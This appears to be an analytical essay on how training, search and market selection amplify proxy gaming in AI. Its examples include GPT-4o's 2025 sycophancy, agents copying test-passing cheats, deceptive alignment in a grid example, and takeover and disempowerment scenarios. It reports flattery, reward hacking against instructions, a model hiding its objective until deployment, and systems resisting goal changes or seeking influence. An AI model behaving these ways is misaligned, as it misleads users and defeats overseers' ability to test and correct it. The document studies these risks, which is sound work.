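| Solves the problem | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Apologizes vaguely | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Falsely promises a refund | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks useful at first, because it prefers solutions to apologies and the reply it overrates is rare. Under best-of-n, the customer gets a false promise whenever at least one draft contains it, and a vague apology only when every draft is one. The average true quality is therefore

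0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

The average starts at 0.74 with one draft, peaks at 0.84 with four, and falls to 0.47 with 100. From 19 drafts onwards, the customer would be better off with no search.

KL-regularized training on the same proxy maximizes the average proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence. Here a smaller λ means stronger optimization. The best solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

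starting probability × e^(proxy score/λ)

| | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true quality | False promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| Best of 4 | 0.47 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| Training, λ = 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 5% |
| Training, λ = 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 7% |
| Best of 100 | 3.10 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 87% |
| Training, λ = 0.004 | 3.05 | 0.637 | 0.471 | 86% |

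Best-of-4 and training with λ = 0.05 have the same KL and proxy score, to the precision shown, but training gives slightly better replies because it solves the problem slightly more often. Some of the extra solutions replace false promises, which lowers the proxy score a little, and others replace vague apologies, which raises it by about the same amount. The two methods give nearly the same results at the strong end. So if training reached its ideal solution, KL would be a reasonable common scale here.

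But that agreement is easy to break. Suppose the chatbot initially began every reply with "Hello" or "Hi," with equal probability, and training happened to make it always say "Hello." This would add 0.69 nats to the KL divergence without changing the proxy score or the true quality. At λ = 0.035, where the replies are about as good as this training can make them, the divergence would rise from 0.60 to 1.29. Someone who looked only at the divergence might conclude that the developer had optimized much too hard.

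Suppose a company chooses among eight vendors, each selling a chatbot that always gives one of the three replies. Choosing one of eight products supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The starting model made the false promise 1 time in 50, so making it the standard reply takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. If none of the eight chatbots makes false promises, the company can't buy one that does, however strictly it follows the ratings. If any of them solves problems, the company will buy one that does and get a quality of 0.9.

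If the vendors had picked up their habits at random, with the starting model's probabilities, the purchase would be the same as best-of-8. At least one vendor's chatbot would make false promises with 15% probability, and average quality would be 0.82. But if one vendor had trained hard on the ratings until its chatbot always made the promise, the company would choose that product. Quality would then fall to 0.4, the level Gans calculates for the limit of extremely strong training. The buyer supplies at most 3 bits in either case, and the harm from its choice depends mainly on what the vendors have already put on sale.

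## How to tell which process widened the gap

A company that buys the top-rated chatbot can get a bad one only if some vendor is already selling a bad one. When several processes contribute to a failure like this, an obvious way to find out what each one did is the *removal test*, in which you remove one process, hold the others fixed, and check whether the proxy divergence remains. The test can show that a process was necessary, but it usually can't show how much of the damage that process caused, because training, search and market selection influence one another.

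### Loops between the processes

Developers can turn market signals into training rewards. Ratings and return visits are customers' reactions to a finished product, but a developer can train the next version to increase them. Meta did this with hearts, and *Moloch's Bargain* used the choices of a simulated audience in the same way.

Training can also produce a model that searches. Developers now use reinforcement learning to get models to reason at length before answering, and such a model may try one approach and switch to another if the first fails. The weights are fixed during this search, but training produced both the model's tendency to search and its way of selecting which approaches to drop.

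Finally, developers can train the results of search back into the weights. AlphaZero, the board game program, learns this way. Before each move in a training game, a tree search looks ahead, guided by the network's estimates of which moves are promising. The search visits moves more often when they turn out well, so its visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Gradient descent then trains the network to predict those counts and the winner of the game, and the next search starts from the improved network. Without search, a finished AlphaZero plays worse but still well, because its weights were trained on the results of a huge number of earlier searches.

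The simplest version for language models is *rejection fine-tuning*. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a test or a reward model picks the best, and the developer trains the model on those answers. In the earlier example, a support chatbot writes pure flattery in 1% of its drafts and the reward model always ranks flattery first, so best-of-10 sends flattery to 9.6% of customers. If the developer trains the chatbot to imitate the chosen replies perfectly, 9.6% of its single drafts will be flattery. A second round of best-of-10 raises this to 63%, and a third to more than 99.9%.

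Two rounds of best-of-10 with perfect imitation in between are equivalent to one round of best-of-100. In this example, average quality rises from 0.49 to 0.81 after the first round and falls to 0.36 after the second, so a developer who checked only the first round would see a clear improvement. Switching off the reward model no longer restores the old behavior, because the flattery is now in the weights. Commercial training contains a milder form of this loop. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions fine-tuning on ideal responses that came from people or existing models.

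### What the removal test can and can't show

Removing a process means choosing something to replace it. A chatbot without search can send its first draft, and a company that ignores ratings can pick a vendor at random. But removing training on ratings means going back to an earlier model, and the result may depend on which one.

The results can be hard to add up even after the replacements are chosen. Gans's three-reply chatbot from the previous section falsely promised a refund in 2% of its drafts, and the proxy slightly overrated that reply. The table shows how often customers get the false promise if the company trains on the proxy (with λ = 0.035), uses best-of-10, or does both.

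| False promises | First draft sent | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the proxy | 2% | 18% |
| Training on the proxy | 7% | 50% |

Together, training and search add 48 percentage points. Removing search lowers the total by 43 points and removing training lowers it by 31, so the two effects sum to 74 points, more than the whole rise. If the processes are added one at a time, each one's share depends on the order. If training comes first, it adds 5 points and search adds 43. If search comes first, it adds 16 and training adds 31 (after rounding). Training is therefore responsible for either a tenth of the rise or two-thirds of it. Averaging the two orders gives training 18 points and search 30, but this is a convention for dividing a total and doesn't correspond to any real division of the damage.

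Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, makes the general point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin was criticizing attempts to divide human traits such as IQ into a share due to genes and a share due to environment. Separate shares make sense only when each cause has the same effect whatever the other is doing. That condition fails in the table, where search adds 16 points without training and 43 points with it.

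Geneticists usually tried to get around this problem by asking how much of the variation in a trait between individuals goes with variation in their genes. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments a population contains. Likewise, if every chatbot vendor trained on the same ratings in the same way, training would explain none of the differences in flattery between their products, even if it had caused all of the flattery.

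Lewontin also showed that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. For example, if two genetic types of plant differ most at high temperatures, keeping them all in a hot greenhouse can make the plants more varied than they were outdoors. Removing an optimization process can likewise widen the gap between proxy and target if that process was limiting another one.

The removal test can also mislead when either of two processes would be enough on its own. In the previous section, best-of-100 alone produced false promises 87% of the time, and very strong training alone produced them 86% of the time. If a company used both and then dropped one, its chatbot would still make false promises about refunds at least 86% of the time. Someone who tested each removal separately might wrongly conclude that neither process mattered.

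Interaction of this kind also appears in the mathematics of *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated how KL-regularized training on a fixed reward changes the share of replies that agree with a user's false belief:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p is the share of agreeing replies before training. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight that grows with its reward. The average weights are m₁ for agreeing replies, m₀ for correcting replies and Z for all replies. Suppose agreeing replies get three times the weight of correcting ones. A model that starts out agreeing 50% of the time rises to 75%, but one that starts at 1% rises only to 2.9%. The rise depends on the product of the reward's bias and the starting model's uncertainty, so it can't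 be divided into a share for each. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar result for best-of-n. They also object that earlier evidence linking preference training to sycophancy was mostly observational and did not cleanly separate the causes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published two explanations, and the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

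OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to its second explanation, this update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

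Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of a model with slightly different training recipes. The company kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

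Before release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it seemed off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts agree that the company had no release test for sycophancy and that it gave the good user numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

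Some users complained immediately. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, GG, which took about 24 hours. This did not eliminate the sycophancy, since GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic.

### Removing the steps one by one

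Neither OpenAI nor the Times describes any best-of-n or other search over replies, so inference-time search probably played little part. The company's internal choice among finished candidates was market selection on a small scale.

Without the thumbs-up reward, HH would probably have flattered users less. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams identified the reward as the main cause, saying they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI has not described training a version of HH without that reward, which would test this directly. It is also unclear how new the signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train its models. If GG had also learned from such data, removing only the extra signal might have produced a model about as sycophantic as GG.

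Removing preference training might not have eliminated the problem either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose more in the later stages, from 82% after preference training to 94% in the final version.

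These results are good evidence that flattery can come from ordinary example conversations. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, a different model that learned partly from the reactions of ChatGPT's users. Comparing a model before and after a stage shows what the stage added to one starting model, so it isn't quite a removal test. The formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that the same biased reward could have a much larger effect on a different starting model.

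The effect of cutting the many candidates down to a handful is harder to guess. For this step, OpenAI used tests that measured intelligence and safety, and none measured sycophancy. Finalists picked at random might have been more flattering than the ones OpenAI chose, or less.

The A/B test mattered more, at least if the finalists differed. HH won because users liked it more, so a random choice among the finalists would probably have released a different model. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say how sycophantic the others were. If they were all about as sycophantic as HH, the test only determined which sycophantic model was released. If HH was an outlier, the test made an unusually sycophantic model the default for a product with 500 million weekly users. In either case, training had to produce the candidate first.

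The A/B test was also a poor safeguard because it shared a proxy with training, namely user approval. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage among the measures it uses in such tests. A model that has learned to earn users' approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. Removing approval from either the reward or the test would have made the test a more independent check on training, which is another reason why the blame can't be divided between the two steps.

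OpenAI overruled the testers' doubts, so removing those doubts would have changed nothing. Giving the testers a veto would probably have stopped HH's release. The model's weights would have been just as bad, but the gap would not have reached users. The result of the removal test therefore depends on whether we measure the gap in a candidate model or in the product people use. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was right to call the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem."

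Without the users' complaints, HH would probably have stayed online longer, which would have made things worse. Market pressure therefore worked both for and against the same behavior. Users in the A/B test preferred HH, but users on the open internet forced its withdrawal within days. The two groups may have been different people, and they certainly gave different kinds of feedback. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, while the public could compare many conversations and laugh at the worst. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

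The pressure later changed direction again. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, found that GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o in ChatGPT but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. A removal test can't measure a single effect of "market selection" in this case, because the result depends on whether one removes the A/B test, the complaints or the goal for daily users.

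### Cheating that spreads between agents

The division into three processes fits GPT-4o fairly well, but it fits AI agents that work in groups less well because they can copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway.

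When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then planted records and changed one detail at a time, which gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% is much higher than the rate for agents working alone, probably because these agents were told that code passing the tests would be accepted. In another experiment, telling this to agents with nothing to copy raised the number of cheats from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

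The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents each, with one planted cheater per network. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbors, but not whether it had been accepted. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

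The contrast between 44% and 2% probably overstates how well the networks isolate copying. Vaid chose where to plant the cheater, but not which agents would later have other cheating neighbors, and those neighborhoods may have differed in other ways. Seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat, even with no cheat in view. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

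The same agents behaved differently from one round to the next, so in the terms of the Price equation, the change was all transmission. Training didn't cause it, since every agent used a released model with fixed weights. Market selection didn't either, because nobody chose among finished systems and successful cheats didn't bring an agent more customers or copies.

Inference-time search comes closest. Treated as one system, a team tries different programs, scores them with a test, and uses the record to carry successful ones into the next round, much like evolutionary search. This fits the teams with accepted labels reasonably well. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, and when an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. A search that keeps high scorers would have discarded those cheats. The agents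 may have learned from the rejected code how to pass a test that honest code could not.

Imitation passes the removal test as a separate contributor. In another of Vaid's experiments, with an empty record and teams as large as 256, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. But without the faulty test there would have been no cheat to copy, and a model must also be willing to copy it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Imitation is therefore better understood as a way for results to spread than as a fourth kind of optimization. It can also spread honest habits. When honest agents posted warnings in the networks, cheating on the first problem reached only 12% instead of 30%.

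In most of these experiments the researcher supplied the first cheat. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an exception. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on, and one agent found a way to exploit the grader on its own. The trick spread within 27 minutes, though about a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

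It is harder to tell how much imitation matters outside experiments. In one incident, OpenAI agents shared exploits through a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, removing the board might have changed their methods more than their willingness to cheat.

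Copied cheating also seems to fade when the conversation ends. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. The cheating could become permanent if developers trained later models on work that automatic tests had accepted, a method called rejection fine-tuning, because this would move the cheat from the shared record into the weights. Whether this would produce lasting misalignment is still unknown.

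## Which process widens the gap in the best-known failure stories

The best-known stories of AI catastrophe describe events that haven't happened, so nobody can rerun them with one process missing. Instead, we apply the removal test to the argument by taking training, search or market selection out of the author's account and checking whether the remaining steps still lead to disaster. The answer differs between stories, partly because some authors never specify which process they mean.

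### The paperclip maximizer

In a few sentences of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. In the story, the superintelligence turns all of the Earth into paperclip factories, then growing parts of space, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

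Bostrom blames the goal on a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the system. He doesn't describe the mistake, so it isn't clear that the number of paperclips was ever a proxy for something else. Another failure in the same paper fits the pattern better. The system creates a world that people might now judge desirable but that turns out to be a false utopia, where things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. The programmers' stated goal is the proxy, and human flourishing is the target.

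The system's power comes largely from planning. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to plan better than people and to invent technologies they don't have, and he describes it as judging its options by how well they serve its current goal. This is inference-time search over plans, with the goal fixed in advance. The same search leads the system to resist changes to its goal, because a system that compares futures by the number of paperclips in them can work out that it would make fewer with a different goal.

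If the machine in Bostrom's paperclip story could bend wire but not plan, the programmers' mistake would only be a nuisance, because somebody could switch the machine off. Equally strong planning would do no harm if the programmers had given the machine the right goal, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would protect it just as the paperclip maker protects its own. Search is therefore necessary for the catastrophe, but the original gap between the system's goal and what people want comes from the programmers' mistake.

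This story includes neither training nor market selection. Bostrom assumed that designers would specify the goal, and he recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal so that it would stay friendly. Today's developers train language models instead, and the learned objective may differ from anything the developers wrote down. A modern version of the story would also need to explain how the goal got into the weights, perhaps through a faulty reward, as with OpenAI's boat-racing agent, or through goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun.

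### The deceptive learned optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training could produce a planner with a goal that nobody chose. This can happen because training may not distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same behavior, as in CoinRun.

In the most worrying case, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls *deceptive alignment*, a model's learned objective differs from the reward, but the model can predict that training will change it if it scores badly. It therefore behaves well for as long as training can still change it.

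The example uses a grid of nine squares. The developers want an agent to go to corner A, but its learned objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The first two of the five rounds are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, an update changes its objective to A. The last three are deployment, with fixed weights. An agent that goes to B in the first round gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training rounds and then to B gets there three times. If the agent understands the rules and cares about all five rounds, it will choose the second plan.

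The argument depends on three conditions. The model's objective must extend beyond the next update, the model must represent, at least roughly, the objective that training selects for, and it must predict that the threat of modification will end. Hubinger and colleagues warn that showing these conditions are possible doesn't show they are likely.

The grid is simple enough for a removal test:

| | Rounds in which the agent goes to B | When the developers first see it |
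|---|---|---|
| Training updates, and planning across rounds | 3 of 5 | After deployment |
| No training updates | 5 of 5 | First round |
| No planning beyond the current round | 1 of 5 | First round |

Removing the updates makes the agent's behavior worse, but the developers would see the problem immediately and could decide not to release the agent. Removing the long-range planning leaves one visible failure, which the next update corrects. But both tests start with an agent that earlier training has already given objective B. If that training had given it objective A, better planning would only have made it reach A more reliably. In this story, training creates the wrong objective, and the agent uses planning to hide that objective and later to pursue it.

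Training may also determine how much planning a model does. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a formula that measures optimization in bits. Suppose a training run supplies P bits, and the model will face N kinds of situation that each call for different behavior. Producing a model that can do x bits of search uses up f(x) bits of training, and the rest is spread evenly over the N situations. The total for each situation is then

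(P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best amount of search is N/2 bits. With 10 kinds of situation, training supplies 997.5 bits for each and search supplies only 5. With 100 kinds, the figures are 75 and 50, and with 200, search supplies all the bits. The formula is a reason to expect more planning from models trained on very varied tasks. But it adds bits of training to bits of search as if they were interchangeable, and it assumes that training finds the best division between them, which gradient descent may fail to do, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

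### Is deception a case of proxy divergence?

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues connect deceptive alignment with the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Performance in training is the proxy, performance in deployment is the target, and the model is the adversary, with goals of its own. On this reading, deceptive alignment counts as proxy divergence. As the model gets better at working out which behavior is rewarded, its training score rises, but its behavior in deployment doesn't improve and may get worse as its abilities grow.

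When a reward model overrates flattery, pushing harder on the reward produces more flattery. But a fully deceptive model behaves the same way in training whether its hidden objective is B or something else, so the reward doesn't favor B over other hidden objectives. Hubinger and colleagues expect the objective to "crystallize" at this stage. It might still drift at random, or shift if training favors simpler or faster models, but the reward has little further effect on it. Training does still reward skill at inferring the intended objective and judging when to follow it. More training could therefore make the eventual harm worse without pushing the model towards the harmful goal.

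The reward may also be exactly right. In the grid, the developers wanted A and rewarded A, so the phrase "powerful optimization of the wrong thing" describes the model's planning but not the training that produced it. A commenter on *Optimisation* made a similar point in Douglas's terms, saying that the main idea is a selective process that finds predictive optimizers with a different objective.

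If the developers kept scoring the agent after release, its score would fall as soon as it went to B, as in CoinRun. So deceptive alignment counts as proxy divergence only if we compare the score in one situation with behavior in another. That comparison helps a developer decide whether to trust a test, but it doesn't show that pressure on the score caused the bad objective.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were certain that no existing system was a dangerous optimizer of this kind. Anthropic's coding experiment has since produced a model that reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims, but it is still hard to trace a model's behavior to a particular process. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into another company's systems. The evaluation group METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, but that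 finding doesn't establish how far training or search during deployment was responsible.

### Getting what you measure

The paperclip maximizer and the deceptive agent are both single systems. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) instead describes a world in which many AI systems are in ordinary use. The essay's two parts rely on different processes.

In Part I, AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure over short periods, but it doesn't help as much with goals they can't. Companies pursue profit, the police try to reduce complaints, and legislators try to look as though they are solving problems. The institutions set these proxies themselves, and at first the proxies work fairly well. Eventually companies make most of their money by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and the police reduce complaints by suppressing them. People patch the proxies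 until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

Christiano's opening example contains two processes. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which work, or build a good model of how Bob behaves and search for actions that will change his vote. The first is trial and error, which could mean training, best-of-n or an ordinary political campaign. The second is inference-time search. Christiano says machine learning will widen the gap by letting people try a huge number of strategies and search over huge numbers of actions, and that this will amplify social forces that already favor measurable goals. He doesn't say how much each of these causes contributes.

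Without the AI systems, companies would still mislead customers and lobby against the public interest, as they do now, but more slowly. Christiano expects any state that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily, which would not happen without competition. But competition can't be the whole explanation. Police departments rarely face rivals, yet one with a capable AI system and a target for reducing complaints could still end up suppressing them. This could happen even with fixed weights, if the system searched for plans that lower the number of complaints. Search over actions is therefore the best candidate for the main driver of Part I, while institutions supply the proxies and competition makes them hard to abandon.

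Some commenters on the post doubted that people would be so helpless, and expected them to use AI to improve their own reasoning and to undo problems such as social media feeds that maximize clicks. Part I's story does depend on AI becoming much better at gaming measures than at helping people notice the gaming. Christiano gives a reason to expect this, which is that persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. How large the difference in ability will be is an empirical question.

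### Influence-seeking systems

Part II begins with training. Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and refines the ones that score well. Some of these policies might seek influence, and they would score well too, because performing well in training is a good way to get influence later. Here the proxy is the training objective, which the developers set. Hubinger and colleagues treat Christiano's influence-seekers as examples of the deceptive models they describe.

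Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find such policies. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

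After training, people's choices matter more. If customers and governments give more power to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain power. The influence-seekers remain useful until society is so dependent on automation that it couldn't recover from many systems failing together. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, some influence-seekers stop cooperating, and their failures set off others.

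Training could still produce influence-seekers without market selection, but they would control much less. If there were no training, the market would have none to spread unless they arose in some other way, which Christiano thinks is possible. He writes that the concern applies both to gradient descent and to engineers who improve an automated company by hand, trying one change after another. This is close to the unifying account. But he then says that avoiding end-to-end optimization may help prevent influence-seeking, because people would understand the resulting reasoning better. So on his account, the process affects how likely the problem is, even if several processes could produce it.

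In the discussion below the post, Christiano said that people should worry about their AI killing everyone only because of the problem in Part II. With Part I alone, he thought developers could probably build systems that avoided killing people, and that things would still look fine on video when humans had lost control. One commenter objected to Part II, arguing that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse and would therefore police one another. Another suggested that these systems might cause a collapse anyway if they expected to seize more power in the chaos or feared that people would otherwise take their power back.

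Christiano has said elsewhere that competitive pressure to develop AI is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. This is a claim about why people would deploy systems they don't trust, so it is compatible with training being the source of the bad objectives. The "main" cause can therefore be training if the question is where influence-seeking comes from, or competition if the question is why nobody waits for a safer method.

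### The production web

Competition between companies drives the main story in AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too quickly for banks and regulators to follow, and form a "production web" that no longer needs people. For a while, people get plenty of cheap goods. By the time they realize that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Industry then uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

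The proxy is roughly production, and the target is people's long-term well-being. No single party sets the proxy, since companies train their software to be productive and the market rewards the companies that produce more. Antitrust law is a weaker defense because it judges companies by a second proxy, consumer welfare, and it is hard to prove harm against companies that sell everything so cheaply.

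Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It also doesn't much matter who is in front.

Critch tells the story in four versions to make the point. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another. In the third, banks automate to avoid being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports. In the fourth, organizations that run on a digital currency transform the economy in little more than a year. People die out in all four. The versions change who does what but all keep competition, so they aren't a removal test for it. Critch also wrote all four endings, so their agreement illustrates the idea of a robust process but isn't evidence that real economies contain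 one.

Critch names competitive pressure as the common factor. But he also writes that the companies' "true objectives" are opaque networks of parameters that people trained to yield productive business practices. In response, Christiano and another commenter argued that if the software served the shareholders, its profits would go to them, and they presumably want to stay alive. In their view, the story depends on AI systems that don't do what their owners want, which is the usual alignment problem.

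Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that almost full alignment is not the same as full alignment. A system that preserved 99.99% of what its owners wanted in each decision could lose nearly all of it over a million decisions, because 0.9999 to the power of a million is practically zero. This is true only if the losses compound and nobody corrects them. If a board restored full alignment every 1,000 decisions, the loss would never exceed about 10%.

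In Critch's account, competition ends such corrections. Boards tell their automated chief executives to consult them less often because rivals are moving faster, and every board wishes the others would stop. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment.

They also disagreed about how much of a disadvantage it is to look after people. Christiano considered a case where the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests only 95%. He estimated that the second owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31%. Critch agreed that the long-run disadvantage is tiny but thought that companies or countries that ignored human values could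 gain a decisive lead early on, before anyone had agreed on limits.

The removal test partly supports both of them. Fewer board meetings would do little harm if the systems did what their owners wanted, and moderately misaligned systems would probably do less damage if the meetings continued. Another commenter combined the two points by saying that competition is the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. On this view, competition widens the gap by removing a check, and training determines what the systems do once the check is gone. Planning matters too, since the original software combines it with language, but Critch says little about how much of the harm depends on it.

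### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a society can drift away from human interests even if each AI system successfully follows the goals people have given it. The argument doesn't require any system to be selfish, whereas Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfish ones.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. In the US, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Ideologies that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities. Voting and consumer choice also give people some control, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter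 more and is easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

The proxies in this story are things that institutions already pursue, such as profit, growth, state power and public attention. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. Automation doubles output to 200 but cuts the workers' share to 10%, so their wages fall by two-thirds, to 20. Output used to track wages because production needed workers, but after automation it no longer does. The gap between proxy and target can therefore widen without any increase in optimization pressure, since no company needs to have pursued profit any harder than before.

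People could still live well from investments, taxes on AI or a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less say. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford land, energy or food. Redistribution may only move the problem from the economy to politics, because a government that supports its citizens, instead of living off their taxes, has less reason to listen to them. This already happens in some oil-rich states.

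Competition drives most of the change. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from other states. This is broader than market selection among AI products, because the choice is often between an AI system and a person, and governments make that choice too. Without this competition, automation would probably slow, giving people more time to object, but might not stop. A government with no rivals might still automate because it prefers officials who never form a power base of their own.

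Training and search make existing incentives more dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to follow bad incentives more effectively than people do, for example by exploring huge numbers of stories and slogans to find whatever holds attention. They don't separate what a system learned in training from what it finds by searching, so we can't use the removal test to assign a definite role to either training or search.

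One of the few current examples that Kulveit and colleagues give is a loop between public attention and training. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations and journalists wrote about them because they were interesting, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Training then passed the pattern on, and even Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, could slip into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues say.

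Christiano's question to Critch applies equally here. If AI systems do what their owners want, couldn't the owners use them to stop the drift? Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressure on one institution spreads to the others. For instance, companies that profit from automation can use some of the profit to lobby against limits and change public opinion. In *Optimisation*, Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, describes "nobody wants this so it won't happen" as one of the most common objections, gives it a little weight, and admits to being unsure how to answer people who find it convincing.

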